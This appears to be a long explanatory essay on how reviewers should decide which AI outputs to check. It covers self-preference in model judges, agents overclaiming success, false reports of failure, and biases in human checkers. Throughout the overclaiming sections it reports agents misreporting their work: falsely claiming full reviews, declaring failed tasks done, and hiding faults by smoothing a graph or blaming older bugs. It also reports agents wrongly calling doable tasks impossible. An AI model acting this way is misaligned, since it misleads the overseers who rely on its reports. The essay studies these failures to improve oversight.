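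The bias may disappear when models revise their work instead of ranking it. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) collected 85 drafts that broke an instruction, such as to write in capitals or include a certain word, and found an edit for each that a checking program confirmed would fix the problem. The model that wrote the draft rejected the edit 15.3% of the time, while a different model that had not seen the draft before rejected the edit 20.4% of the time.

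If anything, the authors were more willing to accept corrections, although the difference could be chance. The researchers caution that the sample can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points, and they used mid-tier models because stronger ones make too few of these mistakes. The outsiders rejected between 9% and 44% of edits, depending on whose drafts they saw. When authors rejected an edit, they nearly always pointed to a flaw in it. One objected that an edit added the required name but spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. The program checked only whether the instructions were followed, so some of those objections may have been right.

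### Where the direction is secure

The case for checking a model's verdicts in favour of its own work is strongest where that work is usually worse than the alternative. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks its staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average when judged by the same standards as human work. In a later round with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees.

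Suppose a model compares its own work with an employee's, and the employee's version is better in 95 of 100 comparisons. If the model chose by coin flip, 95% of its verdicts for itself would be wrong, but only 5% of its verdicts for the employee. Its verdicts for itself are therefore riskier even without self-preference, because its work is rarely better. Any real self-preference would add more wrong verdicts in its own favour.

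For the same reason, it is also fairly certain that a model's verdicts in its own favour need more checking when the questions are hard for it. When the two answers are about equally good, it is uncertain which verdicts need more checking unless someone has measured that model's bias for or against its own answers. When a strong model compares its own answers to easy questions with those of weaker models, its verdicts against itself may be the ones that need more checking.

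As with sycophancy, a reviewer can find out which case applies by using questions with known answers, including many that the judge gets wrong. The reviewer gets *b* by having the judge compare its own wrong answers with correct ones, and *a* by having it compare its own right answers with wrong ones. Replacing the judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers shows how much of *b* comes from authorship. The judge should see every pair in both orders, because order can affect its verdict more than authorship does.

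A judge that mostly picks the first answer it reads will seem to favour itself if its own answer always comes first. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of two answers and found that model judges changed their choice of winner 55% of the time. The judges came from four families of older models, where a family is a set of models from the same developer, such as Llama or Qwen.

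### Using an outside judge

A reviewer could have a different model judge the work instead of checking a model's verdicts on its own work. This removes any preference that depends on authorship, and it is cheaper than human checks. It helps less if most of the errors come from the difficulty of the task. Qwen2.5 14B gave its own wrong answers a 60% probability of being correct, and other models' wrong answers 47%. A different judge of similar ability would presumably be misled about as often as Qwen was by answers it hadn't written, so most of the problem would remain. A more capable judge would do better, but if the reviewer has one, it might be better to have it do the original task.

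An outside judge also has to come from a different model family. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, no judge saw its own answers, but judges from all four families still favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The effect remained when the researchers allowed for human ratings of the answers. It may be partly due to familiarity, since each word of an answer from a judge's own family was, on average, about twice as predictable to the judge as words from other families. Replacing a model with a smaller or newer version from the same developer would therefore leave some of the bias.

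Measuring a judge's bias toward its own model family requires separating that bias from the quality of the family's answers. When Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, the Qwen and Yi judges each had a bias of 7.6 points. The more obvious method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, gave a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the weakest. A reviewer using that method would have checked the Qwen judge closely and trusted the Yi judge.

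A panel of judges from different families can balance out these preferences, but it won't remove mistakes the judges share. Awuni and colleagues cite Kohli's 2026 paper on this problem, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

An outside judge is probably more useful for deciding which verdicts a person should check. In the earlier table, the judge favoured its own answer to a hard question in 178 verdicts, 120 of them wrongly. If an outside judge were right 70% of the time and its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's, it would dispute 84 of the wrong verdicts and about 17 of the right ones. A reviewer who could check 100 verdicts would catch about 83 errors by checking the disputed ones, compared with 67 by choosing at random from all 178.

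The gain is smaller if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the outsider disputes only half of the wrong verdicts. The reviewer would check all 77 disputed verdicts, use the other 23 checks on undisputed ones, and catch about 74 errors. The undisputed verdicts would still be wrong more than half the time, so agreement between the two models wouldn't be a reason to skip them.

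## Should a report of success be checked more than a report of failure?

An agent's report of success can be wrong because the agent misjudged the result or because it misreported what it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* includes an example of misjudgement. A user complained that a program's database tables were missing, and the agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist. The tables were still missing because every instruction for creating them began with a comment, and the agent's code discarded such instructions. In a case of misreporting, Smyth and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read all 240 mathematical proofs in a collection but had opened only one.

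A reviewer has to test or inspect the work to catch a misjudgement, but can catch misreporting from the log of the agent's actions without knowing whether the work is good.

### Misjudging the result

Kaddour and colleagues measured how far models misjudge their own patches (sets of changes to existing code), using 100 programming tasks and three models that newer ones have since replaced. Each model wrote a patch for each task. A fresh copy of the same model then read the patch and estimated the probability that it was correct, without being able to run the tests. Other copies gave estimates before the work began, or after being told to look for bugs.

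| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate before the work | Average estimate after the work | Average estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The models overrated failed patches more often than they underrated working ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for patches that failed were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for patches that worked were below 30%.

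Those percentages show how the models treated failures and successes, but not how often a confident estimate was wrong. That also depends on how well the estimates separated working patches from failed ones, and they barely did. In a random pair of one working and one failed patch, the working patch had the higher estimate 58% of the time for GPT, 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini, compared with 50% by chance.

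Reports of success can need more checking than reports of failure even when a model's reports are unrelated to whether its work succeeded. Suppose a model writes 100 patches, of which 27 work, and reports success on 62 of them regardless of whether they work. About 45 of the 62 reports of success would be wrong (73%), as would about 10 of the 38 reports of failure (27%). Reports of success are nearly three times as likely to be wrong because most patches fail. If 80% of the patches worked, 20% of the reports of success and 80% of the reports of failure would be wrong, and the reviewer should check reports of failure instead. For a model like this, reports of success are more likely to be wrong only when fewer than half of its patches work.

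In this example, checking reports of success wouldn't find more broken patches than checking reports of failure, since 73% of the patches are broken in both groups. The benefit is that it can catch broken patches before someone uses them, whereas nobody was about to use the patches reported as failures.

Other researchers have found the same optimism in different kinds of work. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents, on average, predicted higher scores for themselves than they got. More reasoning made almost no difference, but more information about the task reduced the error. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models that carry out tasks in a physical or simulated space. All eight judged the outcome more accurately after the task than before it, but they still generally overestimated how much they had completed.

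Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures slightly better than those made after it, though the differences could be due to chance. They suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. On one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work and warned that the exact name of a setting would be hard to find. After seeing the patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. *EmbodiedMonitor* instead measured the accuracy of the estimates themselves, and its agents could observe the effects of their actions.

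Confidence scores that are too high may still help to rank outputs. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found confidence useful for ranking, so a reviewer should test it on their own tasks before rejecting it.

Agents seem to misjudge their work most when they get no sign of a mistake. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote code to operate a company's business software and almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was right. The agent got an error message when it misspelled a field name, but not when it made a bad business decision. In one case it decided, without evidence, that damaged LED boards had to go in the fridge, and the code ran without error. A reviewer with little time should first check the decisions that wouldn't trigger an error message.

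Some agents also explain away warnings. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents AI research problems taken from published papers. One agent checked a training log at least six times over eight hours and noticed that it had stopped updating. The agent suggested that the output was waiting in a buffer, but the training had crashed. Another said its system was in a "strong state" when the system's average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method it was meant to beat.

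### When doubt means nothing

Doubt from an optimistic model isn't always strong evidence, even though it resembles criticism from the flatterer in the earlier example. Kaddour and colleagues found a counterexample when they asked copies of each model to estimate the chance of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a task. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, and GPT's from 67% to 63% to 47%.

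The researchers call this "cold feet". Confidence fell just as much on the attempts that succeeded as on those that failed, although the drop looks sensible given that most attempts failed. The average estimates for successes and failures stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successes, by 46 points compared with 38 for failures.

Doubt like this is about as likely in attempts that succeed as in attempts that fail (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so a reviewer who stopped every attempt the model doubted would have thrown away good work along with bad. By the last checkpoint, Claude's average estimate was 10 points below its true success rate, so a model that is too optimistic about finished work can still be too pessimistic halfway through it.

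### Asking the model to look for bugs

With the instruction to look for bugs, the share of failed patches that received a confident estimate fell from 72% to 45%. A model had given an 85% chance of success to one of these failed patches, a one-line change meant to add an identifier to a library website's search results. When told to look for bugs, it found that a later step would drop the identifier, and lowered its estimate to 25%.

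For GPT, though, the instruction lowered estimates by nearly the same amount on failed patches (12 points on average) as on working ones (11 points). A reviewer could get the same benefit at no extra cost by subtracting a fixed amount from each estimate, and a statistical correction of the original estimates was much more accurate than the new prompt. Estimates fell by 18 points on failures and five on successes for Gemini, and by 16 and eight for Claude. This suggests that the instruction helped these two models tell good patches from bad, but neither difference is statistically significant. The search for bugs also cost more than twice as much, at $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

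The models' judgments were no more reliable when they agreed. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome (success or failure) for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those predictions were correct. When they looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those cases.

Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether self-preference, discussed in the previous section, could explain the optimism. On a sample of 25 tasks, GPT estimated an average 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's. Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, which may partly reflect quality, since GPT's patches worked more often in the full set. All four averages were far too high, so having another model judge the patches wouldn't have removed the optimism.

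### Claiming work that did not happen

Smyth and colleagues measured misreporting with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. They ran 1,140 reviews across 12 models. The files for each task were short enough for each of the main models to handle all at once, and the researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even by that generous standard, 67.9% of reviews were incomplete. Of the incomplete reviews, 52.8% falsely claimed full coverage and another 27.5% didn't mention the gap. The researchers call both kinds misleading.

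Some misleading reports contained no false statements. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments program, but it had never opened 85 of them.

To decide which reports to check, a reviewer needs the share of apparently complete reviews that were really incomplete. Claude Opus 5 made 100 reviews. It covered every file in 39, falsely claimed full coverage in 36 and admitted a gap in 25. If it reported all 39 complete reviews as complete, it made 75 claims of completeness, and 36 of them (48%) were false. The same assumption gives these figures for other models:

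| Model | Complete reviews | Incomplete, gap admitted | Incomplete, gap not admitted | Share of reports admitting no gap that were misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 36 | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 40 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 56 | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 75 | 77% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 62 | 78% |
| All 12 models | 366 | 152 | 622 | 63% |

Smyth and colleagues didn't test the assumption, so their study can't show how often an admission of a gap is false. They used the log to label complete reviews automatically, and a model judged the report only when a review was incomplete. If an agent read every file but said it had skipped some, its review would have counted as complete.

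On these tasks, Opus 5's claims of completeness would need more checking than its admissions of a gap, however many of those admissions were false. For example, if it wrongly admitted a gap in 15 of its 39 complete reviews, 15 of its 40 admissions (38%) would be false, compared with 36 of its 60 claims of completeness (60%).

On easier tasks, reports of failure could need more checking than reports of success. Suppose Opus 5 completed 90 reviews out of 100 and still falsely claimed completeness in 59% of the rest. About 6% of its claims of completeness would be false. If it also wrongly admitted a gap in one in 20 of the complete reviews, it would make four or five false admissions and about four true ones. Easier tasks may well be common. Smyth and colleagues designed theirs to be demanding, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce overclaiming, and they warn against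 applying the rates to agents' work in general.

### What the false claims concealed

The researchers had planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents missed 32.4% of the defects in complete reviews and 58.2% in reviews that falsely claimed to be complete. They missed the most, 76.8%, when they admitted that a review was incomplete. A reviewer who receives such a report doesn't need to check whether the admission is true, but someone has to finish the review.

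Assigning more agents to a task made the reports more reliable overall, but it didn't make the agents more candid. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, extra agents that do part of the main agent's work. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of those that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%. On the same assumption as before, the misleading share of reports that disclosed no gap fell from about 52% without subagents to about 31% with them, because more of the reviews were complete.

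False claims are also common in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real programming sessions. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. The share may be lower in reports generally, because users have more reason to challenge false good news than excessive pessimism. On average, resolving one of these problems took 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time.

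According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic now measures false claims of completion in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" as a misaligned behaviour. METR, which evaluates AI models, also reports that models overclaim and that they cheat more on its hardest tasks.

One likely cause is that training can reward a false report as much as a true one. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two cases in which an agent had to deliver audio clips and a tool rejected its first try. One agent apologized, and the other claimed to have delivered the clips. Both later delivered them properly and earned the same reward, because the scoring program checked only the final result.

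After an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. In OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the later GPT-5.6 models' incomplete reviews were still misleading.

### Overselling in everyday use

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes the same problem from a user's side. Greenblatt had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large or difficult projects. The models often skipped the harder parts of a task, implied they had finished, and mentioned problems only in passing or not at all. In one case, an agent ran a script to set up new computers, saw errors showing the script had failed, and reported that the task was done.

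In another case, Greenblatt asked an agent to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests all passed because they tested code that hadn't changed. A reviewer who checked only that the tests had passed would have accepted the work.

Greenblatt found that a second model could help review the work, but the first model's write-up sometimes misled it. The reviews were better when the second model had instructions to ignore the write-up and look for a specific kind of cheating. It also helped to ask the first model whether it had completed all of its instructions, because it typically answered straight away that it hadn't.

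This resembles the "Are you sure?" question, which helped so little in the section on sycophancy. The difference may be that the agent has a record of what it did, whereas asking again about a fake hotel review gives the model no new evidence. Asking takes almost no effort, so a reviewer could ask every agent that reports success, but nobody in this exchange measured how often the answers were right.

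In a reply to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on the forum LessWrong, an AI lab employee argued that current models don't scheme against their developers and generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed about the admissions but was less certain that models never try to cover up mistakes. One user wrote that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something and then blamed the failing test on an older fault, almost never checking whether the test had failed before.

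Another reply quoted the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who had used Claude to write a paper. When he asked Claude to double-check for mistakes, it eventually stopped finding any, but it had dropped some of the uncertainties from a graph and smoothed the curve to make it look better. So it is useful when a model admits a mistake, but the work may still be unsound when it reports none.

These reports come from people who push models hard, and some replies said the problem was milder in other models. Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the problem would be much smaller within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty. The OverclaimBench results are stronger evidence of how often newer models do this, at least for file reviews.

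### Comparing the report with the log

A program can compare the files an agent claims to have read with the files it opened. This takes so little computing that the program can check every report. Suppose Opus 5 made 1,000 reviews like those in OverclaimBench. It would make 750 claims of completeness, 360 of them false. A person checking 200 of these claims at random would catch about 96 false ones, while the program could catch nearly all 360 and free the person for other work.

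Most reports contain claims that are harder to match to a log, such as "this fixes the problem". *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* presents FaithDetector, a tool that uses a model to pick out each claim in a report and look for support in the agent's earlier actions. Its instructions cover the common kinds of false claim, such as citing a test that examined something else. On 419 real reports, FaithDetector scored 93% on a measure that penalizes both missed problems and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers only asked it to find unfaithful claims.

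A log has limits as evidence. In OverclaimBench, agents had read less than half of the lines in 17.8% of the reviews that covered every file. Agents that had read all the evidence for a defect still failed to report it about 17% of the time. Some agents approved a faulty proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form, apparently describing the proof they expected instead of the one in the file. The log would show that they had opened the file, so only someone who checked the mathematics would find the error.

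The reviewer also needs the logs of any subagents. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5, as quoted by Smyth and colleagues, that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

Users have arrived at similar methods on their own. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users how they would respond to various failures. When an agent had misrepresented something, many chose to check its work by hand. One participant routinely read the code changes before accepting them instead of trusting the agent's summary.

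### False reports of failure

Agents also give up on things they could do. Mittal and colleagues collected 6,623 complaints about agents from Reddit. In 10.3% of them, the agent had misreported its actions, usually by claiming to have done something it hadn't. In 3.1%, it had misdescribed its tools, as when one insisted that it couldn't send email although it had access to a Gmail account. Complaints don't show how common each problem is, because people can only complain about what they notice. The 73 users who rated the problems considered misreported actions serious and hard to notice, but gave misdescribed tools an average severity of only 1.8 out of 5.

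That low rating makes sense if the user knows the agent is wrong and can tell it to try again. A false report of failure does more harm when nobody questions it. One agent in *ResearchGym* started three training jobs, saw that their logs were empty, concluded that the jobs had failed, and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. The Redwood Research post also describes agents declaring difficult tasks impossible when they probably weren't.

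In some settings, unreported success is a bigger problem than falsely reported success. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that had to reach a goal in a simulated space and then report that they had finished. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 attempts but never reported it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report only four of its successes. A reviewer who assumed that every agent was too optimistic would have missed about half of InternVL3.5-38B's successes.

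The direction of the bias can also change with what counts as success. In the LessWrong discussion, someone who runs a security company wrote that when a model finds nothing wrong with a program, it tends to report "vacuous" problems that don't matter. For an agent whose job is to find faults, the with-bias output is a report of a fault rather than "I found nothing."

Whether to check reports of failure therefore depends on how often the agent succeeds and on what happens to the work it gives up on. In the example with 27 working patches out of 100, a wrong report of failure would have to do about 2.7 times as much harm as a wrong report of success to deserve equal attention. That is unlikely if someone will run the task again, but quite possible if the report leads people to drop a promising project. A report that a task can't be done deserves a check even from an agent that is usually too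 optimistic, because often nobody works on the task again. A report that the task is unfinished usually leads to more work, which will expose any mistake.

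## Do human overseers check the right outputs?

The calculations so far assume that reviewers follow a rule to choose what to check, and they mostly assume that the checks find errors. People who choose for themselves tend to look hardest at outputs they dislike or did not expect. Checking can also leave them more confident in a wrong answer.

### What people choose to check

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied how much evidence people want before they accept a conclusion. Another psychologist, Dan Gilbert, describes one of their experiments in a passage quoted by Decision Science News, a blog about research on decisions. Participants turned over cards to judge a student's intelligence and could stop whenever they had reached a conclusion. Most of the cards made him look bad. Participants who disliked the student stopped after a few cards,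 while those who liked him kept going, looking for a reason to say something nice.

In another study, participants put saliva on a paper strip that supposedly tested for an enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants who thought this meant they had the deficiency waited longer before accepting the result than those who thought it meant they were healthy.

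People seem to treat arguments in a similar way. Edwards and Smith (1996) say it is widely accepted that people scrutinize arguments that conflict with their beliefs and take compatible ones at face value.

When a model tends to flatter, people with this habit look for mistakes in its criticism and accept its praise, which is the reverse of directional checking.

It is sometimes right to check a model's objections more than its agreement. By the earlier calculation, an expert who is nearly always right should do so. A beginner who is right half the time should check the agreement more, but probably enjoys being told they are right as much as the expert does, and so may have the same habit.

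### Speaking against interest lowers scrutiny

Some surprises make people check less. Priester and Petty (1995), in *Source Attributions and Persuasion*, proposed that people who prefer to avoid mental effort stop scrutinizing a message when they can assume its source is honest. To measure scrutiny, researchers give some participants strong arguments and others weak ones. Careful readers should find the strong arguments more persuasive, so a small difference in persuasion between the groups suggests careless reading.

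*Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001) summarizes an experiment in which participants trusted a source more when it argued against its own interest, and the quality of its arguments made less difference to them. This was clearest among people who don't particularly enjoy thinking. Those who do enjoy it read carefully either way.

Petty and colleagues then tested whether surprise alone has this effect. They had 66 students read the opening of an essay about who should receive a scholarship. On a scale from −3 to 3, students rated the writer's trustworthiness at 0.83 when he recommended himself and 1.86 when he recommended someone else. They rated it at 1.36 when he recommended a group he belonged to and 0.87 when he recommended a different group, a difference that could be due to chance. Recommending the other group surprised readers but didn't make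 him seem more trustworthy. In a second experiment, with 288 students, this kind of surprise led students to read more closely.

A model's criticism could therefore make users check more or less carefully. A user who knows that the model tends to flatter may treat its criticism like the essay of the student who recommended someone else, and accept it without much thought. A user who doesn't know this is just surprised, and looks closer. Knowing about the bias could turn users' usual habit into something like directional checking, but they could also accept criticism they should have checked. These experiments measured how carefully people read persuasive essays, not whether they found errors.

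### Checks that miss errors

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave their own answer, questioned GPT-3.5, an older model, and then answered again. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model's initial answer was right on exactly three of the four.

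Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. Accepting the model's initial answer every time would have given 75%.

Their results also give a rough estimate of how well these checks worked. The model initially got 192 questions wrong, and participants ended up with the right answer on 72 of them (37.5%). In 20 of those, the model had itself switched to the right answer during the conversation. The overall accuracy of 71% implies that participants rejected about 18% of the model's right answers.

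At those rates, checking reduces the number of errors only if

class error rate × 0.375 > (1 − class error rate) × 0.18,

which means that about a third of the class must be wrong. In the example where half of the users' claims are true, 34% of agreements are wrong. In 100 agreements, these checkers would fix about 13 errors and introduce 12. In 100 disagreements, of which 9% are wrong, they would fix three and introduce 16. Poor checkers therefore make it more important to choose the right class, and may do harm in the other one.

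Checkers' mistakes also make it harder to find out whether agreements or disagreements are wrong more often. The same checkers would mark about 25% of the agreements and 20% of the disagreements as wrong, so a real gap of 25 percentage points would look like 5. A reviewer should include some outputs with known answers to measure the checkers' mistakes. These figures come from people without expert knowledge who could consult only the model, so they shouldn't be applied to professional reviewers.

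The second experiment gave people a better chance. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave their own estimate, saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Later in the study, participants could earn a $15 bonus for each right answer.

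Researching the model's answer made participants more confident in it on average, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of its claims. For example, an answer about surgery might contain five true statements and a wrong conclusion drawn from them. Someone who looks up the statements and finds them all true may feel that they have checked the conclusion too.

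The research helped somewhat, since participants moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, no better than if they had accepted every answer. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answers and averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more, and two of them, at 88% and 90%, beat all 106 participants who had seen the model's answers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but seeing an answer first may have pulled both good and bad researchers towards the model's accuracy, which would explain the difference in spread.

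Two attempts to help the checkers had mixed results. In the first experiment, half the participants read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it. They did better on the questions where the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall. In the second, half received the model's list of points to research. This didn't help, perhaps because experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to lead to useful information. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026, conference version) cautions that these results apply only to the simple methods and settings tested.

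### The anti-bias adviser

People also have to decide how much to trust an adviser whose answers they can't check. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) studied this in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*. They briefly showed people two boxes of dots and asked which held more. Participants answered, said how confident they were, heard from a computerized adviser, and could then change their answer.

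In one experiment, three advisers were each right 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often overall. They differed in when they agreed. All three agreed with 30% of participants' wrong answers, but they agreed with right answers at these rates:

| Participant's confidence | Bias-sharing adviser | Unbiased adviser | Anti-bias adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Middle | 70% | 70% | 70% |
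| High | 80% | 70% | 60% |

The anti-bias adviser was the most informative because its advice was strongest when participants were unsure and needed it. If someone is 55% sure of an answer and the anti-bias adviser disagrees, the likelihood ratio is 70/20, or 3.5, in favour of the answer being wrong, and they should become only 26% sure of it. If the bias-sharing adviser disagrees, the ratio is 70/40, and they should still be 41% sure. The two advisers' ratios are swapped when the participant is confident, but this matters less because someone who is 95% sure should keep their answer whichever adviser disagrees. By the researchers' measure, the anti-bias adviser was about 8% more informative than the bias-sharing one.

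Whether people recognized this depended on feedback. The 25 participants who heard a tone after each wrong final answer trusted the anti-bias adviser most and the bias-sharing one least. The 23 who got no such feedback trusted the bias-sharing adviser most, although its lead over the anti-bias adviser could have been due to chance.

In another experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied advisers' accuracy and their agreement with participants separately. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings followed how often an adviser agreed with them, not how often it was right. One adviser agreed with about 83% of their wrong answers and 79% of their right ones, so its agreement was, if anything, a slight sign of error. Participants used advice somewhat better than their ratings suggested, since they changed their answers more in response to accurate advisers.

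Checks can provide the missing feedback only for the outputs people check. Someone who checks a model's objections but never its agreement will learn how reliable the objections are, and may keep trusting the agreement because it is pleasant.

### True examples that mislead

A model can also mislead people without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a chatbot that picks examples to fit what the user already believes. Suppose 100 people see the numbers 2-4-6 and guess the rule behind them. Sixty guess "numbers that go up by two" and 40 guess "even numbers". If the chatbot shows each person more examples of the rule they guessed, both groups will become more confident, but the 100 people as a whole will be no closer to the truth.

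Batista and Griffiths prove that this happens even to people who update their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' theorem, as long as they think the examples come from the real rule rather than from their own guess. On average, the probability they give to each rule stays the same, no matter how many examples they see.

They then tested this on 557 people, using GPT-5.1. The real rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Participants saw 2-4-6, made a guess, and received new examples in two further rounds. The share who found the rule depended on how the chatbot chose the examples:

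| Chatbot | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Showed examples that contradicted the user's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the user, with no instructions about examples | 11.8% |
| Showed examples that fitted the user's guess | 8.4% |
| Had only basic instructions for running the task | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic versions did. The difference between showing fitting and contradicting examples could be due to chance, but the difference between the ordinary chatbot and random examples is too large to be.

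This is a problem for any method that checks outputs one at a time. When the researchers told the chatbot to fit the user's guess, its examples also had to follow the real rule, so a reviewer who checked 8-10-12 would find it correct. That check wouldn't reveal the missing examples, such as 2-8-14, that would have shown the user their guess was too narrow. To detect the omission, a reviewer has to compare the model's selection with a random one, or ask the same question with a different guess attached.

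### Do people already allow for flattery?

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found a more encouraging result. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first discussed the decision with a chatbot for a few minutes. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one that the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic.

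The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, and 62% of its arguments supported the way the user was leaning. Yet the gap between people leaning in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with deciding alone, when it should have grown if they took the arguments at face value. People's errors also became smaller on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the gap to grow.

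With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the arguments supported the user, and the gap was about the same as when people decided alone. So flattery mostly cancelled the benefit of the advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it. A user who knows that the chatbot nearly always finds something nice to say may take mild praise as a bad sign. A chatbot that flatters more than users expect would still mislead them, as the more sycophantic one seems to have done. People who used AI less than once a week moved less towards each other, which fits the idea that users learn to allow for flattery with experience.

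A simpler explanation is that people could have learned from the facts the ordinary chatbot supplied, and from the 38% of its arguments that went against their leaning, without making any allowance for flattery. A more sycophantic chatbot gave them less to learn from, so the gap would shrink less on this explanation too. Frequent users might just be better at getting useful answers. The experiment shows that sycophantic advice can help people on balance, but not that they correct for the sycophancy.

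Allowing for flattery also has limits. In the number task, a user who knew that the examples simply followed their guess could have avoided becoming overconfident, but they still couldn't have worked out the real rule, because the examples didn't contain enough information.

### Correcting twice

If some overseers do allow for flattery, more checking could lead them to correct for it twice. It's reasonable to discount a model's agreement before checking it, since the discount is a reason to check, but it's a mistake to keep discounting it once the check has shown whether the agreement is warranted.

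In the earlier example, 250 of the 725 agreements were wrong. If a reviewer checks 200 of them perfectly and fixes the 69 errors found, 181 of the 525 unchecked agreements are still wrong. That is 34%, so the original discount is still right for the unchecked outputs, while the checked ones need no discount. Labelling the checked outputs keeps users from trusting the unchecked ones too much or the checked ones too little.

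Averages can go wrong in the same way. Before any checks, the model says that 72.5% of users are right, and the correction for its known error rates turns this into the true figure of 50%. After the reviewer has fixed 69 errors, the records say that 65.6% are right. Applying the same correction to that number gives

(0.656 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 35%.

The reviewer would conclude that only about a third of users are right, when half are. The correction has to use the model's original verdicts.

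### Should checkers know about the bias?

A third way to correct twice for the same bias is for checkers to become stricter. A reviewer sends more agreements for checking because agreement is suspect, and the checkers, knowing this, reject doubtful cases they would otherwise have passed.

None of the experiments above compares how well people find a model's errors with and without knowing the direction of its bias. Recchia and colleagues told their participants that the model was sometimes wrong, but not in which direction. The closest evidence on warnings concerns persuasion. A Macmillan psychology textbook cites a 1979 study by Petty and Cacioppo in which people found arguments less convincing if they knew in advance that someone meant to persuade them. This shows that a warning can make people more resistant to persuasion, but a good checker also has to accept correct answers.

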